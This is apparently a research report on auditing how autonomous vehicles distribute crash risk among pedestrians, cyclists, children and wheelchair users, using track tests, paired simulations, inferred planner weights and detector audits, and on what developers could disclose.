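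Using a model instead of people to make the comparisons saves labour, but that model then helps determine how the driving system distributes risk. Yoldas and colleagues found that several such models changed their stopping decisions depending on a pedestrian's perceived traits, and a driving model could learn that pattern from them. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that success depends critically on how well the comparisons reflect real human preferences. A single preference score would not show whether the driving model had begun to leave cyclists less room.

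### Principles in plain words

A developer can instead write instructions for a language model to score the driving. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), a model scored simulated driving against a short prompt, and the researchers added the score to the reward. The prompt prioritized avoiding collisions, keeping to about 30 metres per second when safe, and driving smoothly. It didn't say how to divide risk between people.

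Suryana and colleagues tested more detailed principles on three versions of GPT-4.1, now an old model. They used the opening section's case of a cyclist and a double line that forbids overtaking, where most experts had recommended overtaking if the other lane was empty. Without written principles, every version stayed behind the cyclist in all 30 runs. The researchers then supplied 13 considerations, including safety, legality, comfort and fairness, with avoiding physical harm always first. With these, the largest version overtook in 20 runs, and in all 30 when they also told it to reason in steps. The smallest overtook only when told to reason in steps, and then in at most 11 runs.

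The principles changed the decision, but so did details that should not matter. With an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, the largest model chose to overtake in 93% of runs when it could explain itself at length, and in none when the researchers asked for a few sentences. The long answers took almost 20 seconds to generate, by which time the oncoming car would have passed. A vehicle waiting behind made overtaking more likely, so an impatient driver's presence can increase the danger to the cyclist and the oncoming driver. A passenger in a hurry made overtaking less likely, the opposite of what Bao and colleagues found for merging.

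The model's initial tendencies also matter. *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) classified models' answers to driving dilemmas. The smaller version of Qwen2-VL gave egoist answers 87% of the time, while the larger one gave utilitarian answers 99% of the time. A developer who switched to the smaller version to save computing power could change whom the car protects, even if the instructions stayed the same.

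### Unfamiliar streets

Little evidence shows that a trained preference carries over to scenes unlike the training data. Li and Okhrin tested their system on 75 scenes not used in training, but these came from the same collection as the training scenes. Mbrice and colleagues built their test and training scenarios from the same rules. The model in *Drive My Way* reproduced distinct styles even for two drivers absent from its training, but a style of acceleration is easier to observe than a willingness to protect cyclists.

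Detection tests suggest how badly learned behaviour can carry over to different conditions. In one of Katare and colleagues' tests, a model's overlap score for cyclists fell from 53.6% in normal conditions to 8.3% at night, while its score for pedestrians fell only from 86.1% to 78.5%. A driving policy that depended on this detector would protect cyclists much less after dark, even if it still gave their safety the same weight.

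Nearly all the driving results come from simulators, recorded scenes or written questions. In one exception, *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose models drove a real Toyota Corolla around an empty car park at less than 3 metres per second, with a safety driver's foot on the brake. Whether the models would drive at all depended on how the researchers worded the task. Because nobody else was there, the test could not show how the models would divide risk.

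A system can also do well in familiar traffic without having learned to protect other people. Li and Okhrin's system with a limit only on its own risk still cut the risk to others by three-quarters, because avoiding a crash usually protects everyone. In most scenes, it would be hard to tell apart from a system trained to protect others. The two would differ most where the car can make itself safer by endangering somebody else, and such scenes are rare in ordinary recordings.

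## How an outsider can check whose risk a system favours

An outsider can test how the machine behaves around different people, but cannot look up a rule for allocating risk in a trained network. Some tests need only the vehicle, while those that need its software, records of its trips or the developer's own images can help show which part of the system causes a difference. Published track tests have found large differences in how cars respond to different dummies, but they cover only the automatic brakes of ordinary cars and use very few kinds of pedestrian dummy.

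### Track tests with dummies

In a typical track test, a dummy on a moving platform crosses in front of a car, and the test driver does not brake. AAA, a US motoring organisation, ran tests of this kind on four cars (*Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection*, 2019). At 20 mph, the cars hit an adult dummy in 60% of runs and a dummy of a seven-year-old in 89%.

| Car (2019 model) | Avoided the adult | Avoided the child |
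|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 4 |
| Honda Accord | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The Camry stopped for the adult every time but never braked or gave a warning for the child. If the car were equally likely to stop in both tests, a split this complete would occur once in 126 times.

But AAA changed two things at once. The adult crossed in the open, while the child came out from between two parked cars. Toyota warned in the Camry's manual that the system might not detect people running out from behind a vehicle, so the parked cars could explain the whole difference. To isolate the effect of size, an auditor would also have to send the adult out from between the parked cars and the child across the open road.

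AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) repeated the night test on newer versions of the same four models. The cars avoided the adult dummy in 60% of runs at 25 mph, up from none in 2019. The tests did not include a child dummy, so they do not show whether braking for children improved as much.

Clothing can matter as much as size. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests of three 2023 cars in the dark with an adult dummy in four outfits. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run. The other two cars hit it in more than four-fifths of runs. The table shows how much they slowed on average from 25 mph, using low beams.

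| Outfit | Honda CR-V, unlit road | Honda CR-V, lit crossing | Mazda CX-5, unlit road | Mazda CX-5, lit crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 39% | 30% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 62% | 38% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Reflective strips on limbs and joints | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strips resembled the pattern on road workers' clothing. That pattern helps human drivers recognise a moving person, but it made automatic braking ineffective on these two cars. The CR-V had earned a rating of "advanced" in the institute's normal night test, which could not have revealed the problem because its dummies always wear black shirts and blue trousers.

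### Current European tests and the people they leave out

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, runs a much larger set of tests. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) includes adults who walk or run across the road, walk along it ahead of the car, or cross as the car turns, and a child who runs out from behind parked vehicles. The crossing tests cover speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, by day and at night. The child's scenario is worth a quarter of the pedestrian points.

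The child dummy appears only in that scenario, so the results still don't separate the effect of size from the effect of an obstructed view. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, reproduces a working draft that listed a child as a variation on the adult crossing and turning tests. That variation would have made it possible to separate the two effects. In the 2026 scheme, manufacturers instead use their own data from real roads to show that a system copes with different types and appearances of road user. The track conditions in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) include the dummy's speed and position, roadside clutter, obstructions and glare, but not clothing or body shape.

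The protocol includes one size of adult and one size of child. It includes no wheelchair users, no people with walking frames or white canes, and no variation in skin tone. Euro NCAP has gone further for people inside the car. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* describes its work on protecting occupants of different ages, sexes and body sizes more equally.

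Track tests include the sensors, software and brakes together, which makes their results easy to interpret. But each test has few runs, so it can miss small differences. A car that stops in all five runs could still have a true collision rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

Most dummy tests also measure how well a car protects one person, not how it divides risk between several. An auditor could test how a car divides risk by placing a cyclist dummy on one side of the lane and an oncoming vehicle target on the other, then measuring how close the car passes to each. Anyone can buy a Camry for such a test, but Waymo does not sell its taxis, so an outsider would need the company's cooperation or a regulator's help to test one.

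### Changing one person in a simulated street

A simulator lets an auditor change the pedestrian while keeping the street, traffic and weather the same, much as Yoldas and colleagues did with written scenes. The auditor can run each scene twice and compare when the car brakes, how fast it is going and how much room it leaves the pedestrian.

Suppose an auditor runs each of 1,000 scenes twice, first with a person on foot and then with a wheelchair user moving at the same speed.

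| What the car does | Scenes |
|---|---|
| Stops for both | 940 |
| Stops for neither | 20 |
| Stops only for the person on foot | 32 |
| Stops only for the wheelchair user | 8 |

Only the 40 scenes in the last two rows can show whether the car treats the two people differently. If the car favoured neither, those scenes should split roughly evenly. A split as uneven as 32 to 8 would then happen by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the auditor could detect the difference even though the overall stopping rates, 97.2% and 94.8%, look similar.

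The auditor can also find out which part of the system causes the difference. If the simulator produces camera images, the test covers the detector and the planner together. If it gives the planner a correct list of the people present, any difference comes from the planner. When replacing an adult with a child, the auditor should run one version at the same walking speed, to test the response to the child's appearance, and another with a child's more erratic movements, which is closer to a real encounter.

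This method would miss any fault that depends on details the simulator gets wrong. A detector might recognise every computer-generated wheelchair and still miss real ones, so an auditor should repeat some of the scenes on a track. In Euro NCAP's emergency braking tests, manufacturers may already use simulation to predict how their cars will perform, and a laboratory checks randomly chosen cases on a track. A regulator could ask for paired scenes to be tested in the same way.

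### Working back from behaviour to weights

An auditor with records of real trips can look for the trade-offs that would explain the car's passing distances and speeds. A planner chooses the path with the lowest total penalty, so each choice implies that the alternatives had penalties at least as high. Several choices together can narrow down the weight the planner gives to each factor in the penalty. A learned driving system may have no explicit weights, but the same calculation still describes the trade-off its behaviour implies.

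For a car overtaking a cyclist, the auditor might assume the cost

C = w · R_cyclist + R_others

where R is expected harm and w is the weight on the cyclist's harm compared with everyone else's. The car should move further out whenever w times the reduction in the cyclist's risk exceeds the increase in the risk to others. In this invented example, the car passes at 1.5 metres on both roads.

| Road | Possible move | Cyclist's risk falls by | Others' risk rises by | Car makes the move? | Implied weight w |
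|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 1.0 to 1.5 m | 3 | 2 | Yes | at least 0.67 |
| Busy | 1.5 to 2.0 m | 1 | 3 | No | at most 3 |
| Quiet | 1.5 to 2.0 m | 1 | 0.8 | No | at most 0.8 |

The weight must be between 0.67 and 0.8, so the car counts harm to the cyclist about three-quarters as much as the same harm to others.

That conclusion depends on the auditor's risk estimates. If moving out reduces the cyclist's risk by only half as much as estimated, the same driving implies a weight between 1.33 and 1.6, and the car appears to favour the cyclist. A developer who disputes the result will probably dispute those estimates, so the auditor should publish the range of weights that plausible estimates allow. The car may also have stayed at 1.5 metres to avoid crossing a line, a reason the formula leaves out.

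Speeds show in the same way how a system trades time against the risk of injury. Suppose slowing down past a row of parked cars would delay the passengers by three seconds and prevent one serious injury in every ten million passes. Cars that never slow there save their passengers a total of 30 million seconds, or just under a year, for each serious injury that slowing would have prevented.

If the auditor relies on the car's own records, the method misses anyone the car failed to detect. A log might show the car keeping to the centre of an empty lane when it was passing close to a child it had not detected. Roadside cameras would avoid this problem and need no permission from the developer, though they would cover only a few streets.

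### Audits inside the company

A developer can measure its own detector directly, and could let an independent auditor do the same. As in the published tests, this requires images labelled by group, with enough people in each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between miss rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

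people in each group. For miss rates of 44% for children and 24% for adults, that is about 85 of each. Children made up only 3% of the people in Li and colleagues' test images, so finding 85 would mean labelling about 2,900 pedestrians. Smaller gaps need far more people, and the stricter calculation by Wilson and colleagues asked for thousands.

Automated labelling would save much of this work. Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues tested CLIP, an older model that scores how well a caption fits an image, in *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets*. They labelled each person with the best-matching caption, such as "a photo of a young person". CLIP labelled gender correctly for 99% of celebrity portraits, but for only 71% of pedestrians from a driving simulator. Its accuracy on the simulator images was 73% for skin colour and 59% for age. On two small sets of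 real street images, it was about 90% for gender but only 65% and 68% for age.

Such errors can hide a gap. Only 34% of the simulated people whom CLIP labelled as children were children, while 89% of those it labelled as adults were adults. Suppose a detector misses 44% of real children and 24% of real adults, and the labelling errors are unrelated to whether it finds someone. The measured miss rates would then be

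- labelled as children: 0.34 × 44% + 0.66 × 24% = 30.8%
- labelled as adults: 0.89 × 24% + 0.11 × 44% = 26.2%

The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 4.6, so detecting it would take about 1,500 people in each group instead of 85. Newer models probably label people more accurately, but an auditor should still have humans check a sample and correct the results for the errors they find. Gannamaneni and colleagues also used only large, single figures in their real images, which left 123 people and excluded the small figures that detectors miss most often.

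Labels also create a privacy problem, because they can record the ethnicity or disability of people who never agreed to appear in the images. EU data protection law restricts how companies process this information. A company could keep only the totals for each group and delete the individual labels. It could also film volunteers, including wheelchair users, who rarely appear in ordinary street images.

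Auditors can get pedestrians' personal traits from human annotators or volunteers and have the driving model decide only whether to stop. They then don't need to bypass the model's protections against profiling, which Yoldas and colleagues conclude may be necessary because GPT-4o refused to guess personal traits in FairYield. This method also measures how the car treats people who belong to a group, whether or not the model classifies them correctly, which matters more to pedestrians.

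### What developers could disclose

Koopman and Widen argue that lower total harm is not enough to make a driverless car acceptably safe. They want the car compared with human drivers in similar conditions and similarly equipped vehicles, and they want no net transfer of risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups. The car should almost never drive negligently and should handle other people's mistakes well. Its developer should follow industry safety standards, reduce unreasonable risks in each kind of behaviour, and address ethics and equity, including transparency.

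Koopman and Widen explain why each behaviour needs to be examined separately. They imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90% but causes all the remaining deaths by rolling through stop signs. The total looks excellent, yet the developer has left an obvious fault unrepaired. US regulators already tend to work this way, usually issuing recalls over a particular dangerous behaviour rather than a vehicle's overall crash rate. Koopman and Widen also want developers to consider groups such as children, people with disabilities, road workers and people in distinctive ethnic clothing, and the reflective-strip result shows why clothing belongs on that list.

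A developer could make these checks easier by stating its allocation rule in the safety case, the structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough to deploy. Koopman and Widen describe one rule for emergencies. Once the software predicts that the car is likely to hurt someone, it may try to reduce the harm, but it may not choose a path that hurts anyone who would have been safe on the existing path. The car could not swerve away from a tree into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. Koopman and Widen accept that the rule may not minimise total harm, but consider it defensible and fairly easy to implement. An auditor could test it by simulating emergencies with a bystander beside the road.

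That rule does not cover everyday driving. For everyday driving, the safety case could state the maximum extra risk the car may impose on a cyclist to save its passengers a minute, or how much more often the detector may miss a child than an adult. Auditors could then test the car against these limits.

Crash reports could include the injured person's age band, any mobility aid they were using, and whether they were inside or outside the vehicle. Police records usually include age, so researchers could estimate how often human drivers injure children and compare fleets against that rate. Even small injury counts would be useful. If human drivers would have injured ten child pedestrians over the same distance and a fleet injured two, the 95% range for the fleet's rate would be 2% to 72% of the human rate, which is good evidence that the fleet injures children less often but not of how much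 less.

### Secrecy, gaming and liability

Companies already cite commercial secrecy to withhold parts of their crash reports. Koopman and Widen object that companies redact details, such as the crash location, that are arguably not technical. The case for secrecy is stronger for source code or training images than for a miss rate or a victim's age band. A regulator could let an auditor examine the confidential material and publish only the results.

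Developers could also object, with reason, that companies may tune their systems to a published test. Palao and colleagues found that some cars with high scores in the basic tests braked much less effectively after small changes, such as added traffic cones. Random selection and unpublished test scenes reduce the problem, and the auditor can still publish how it calculates the score.

Liability is probably the strongest reason for a company to stay silent, because a published gap in detection could help an injured child's family prove that the company knew about it. If regulators required the same tests from every developer, no company would put itself at a disadvantage by publishing first, and families could see whether a better detector was available.

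In 2026 Waymo, the only US operator that voluntarily discloses its mileage, published separate crash figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but none for children or wheelchair users.
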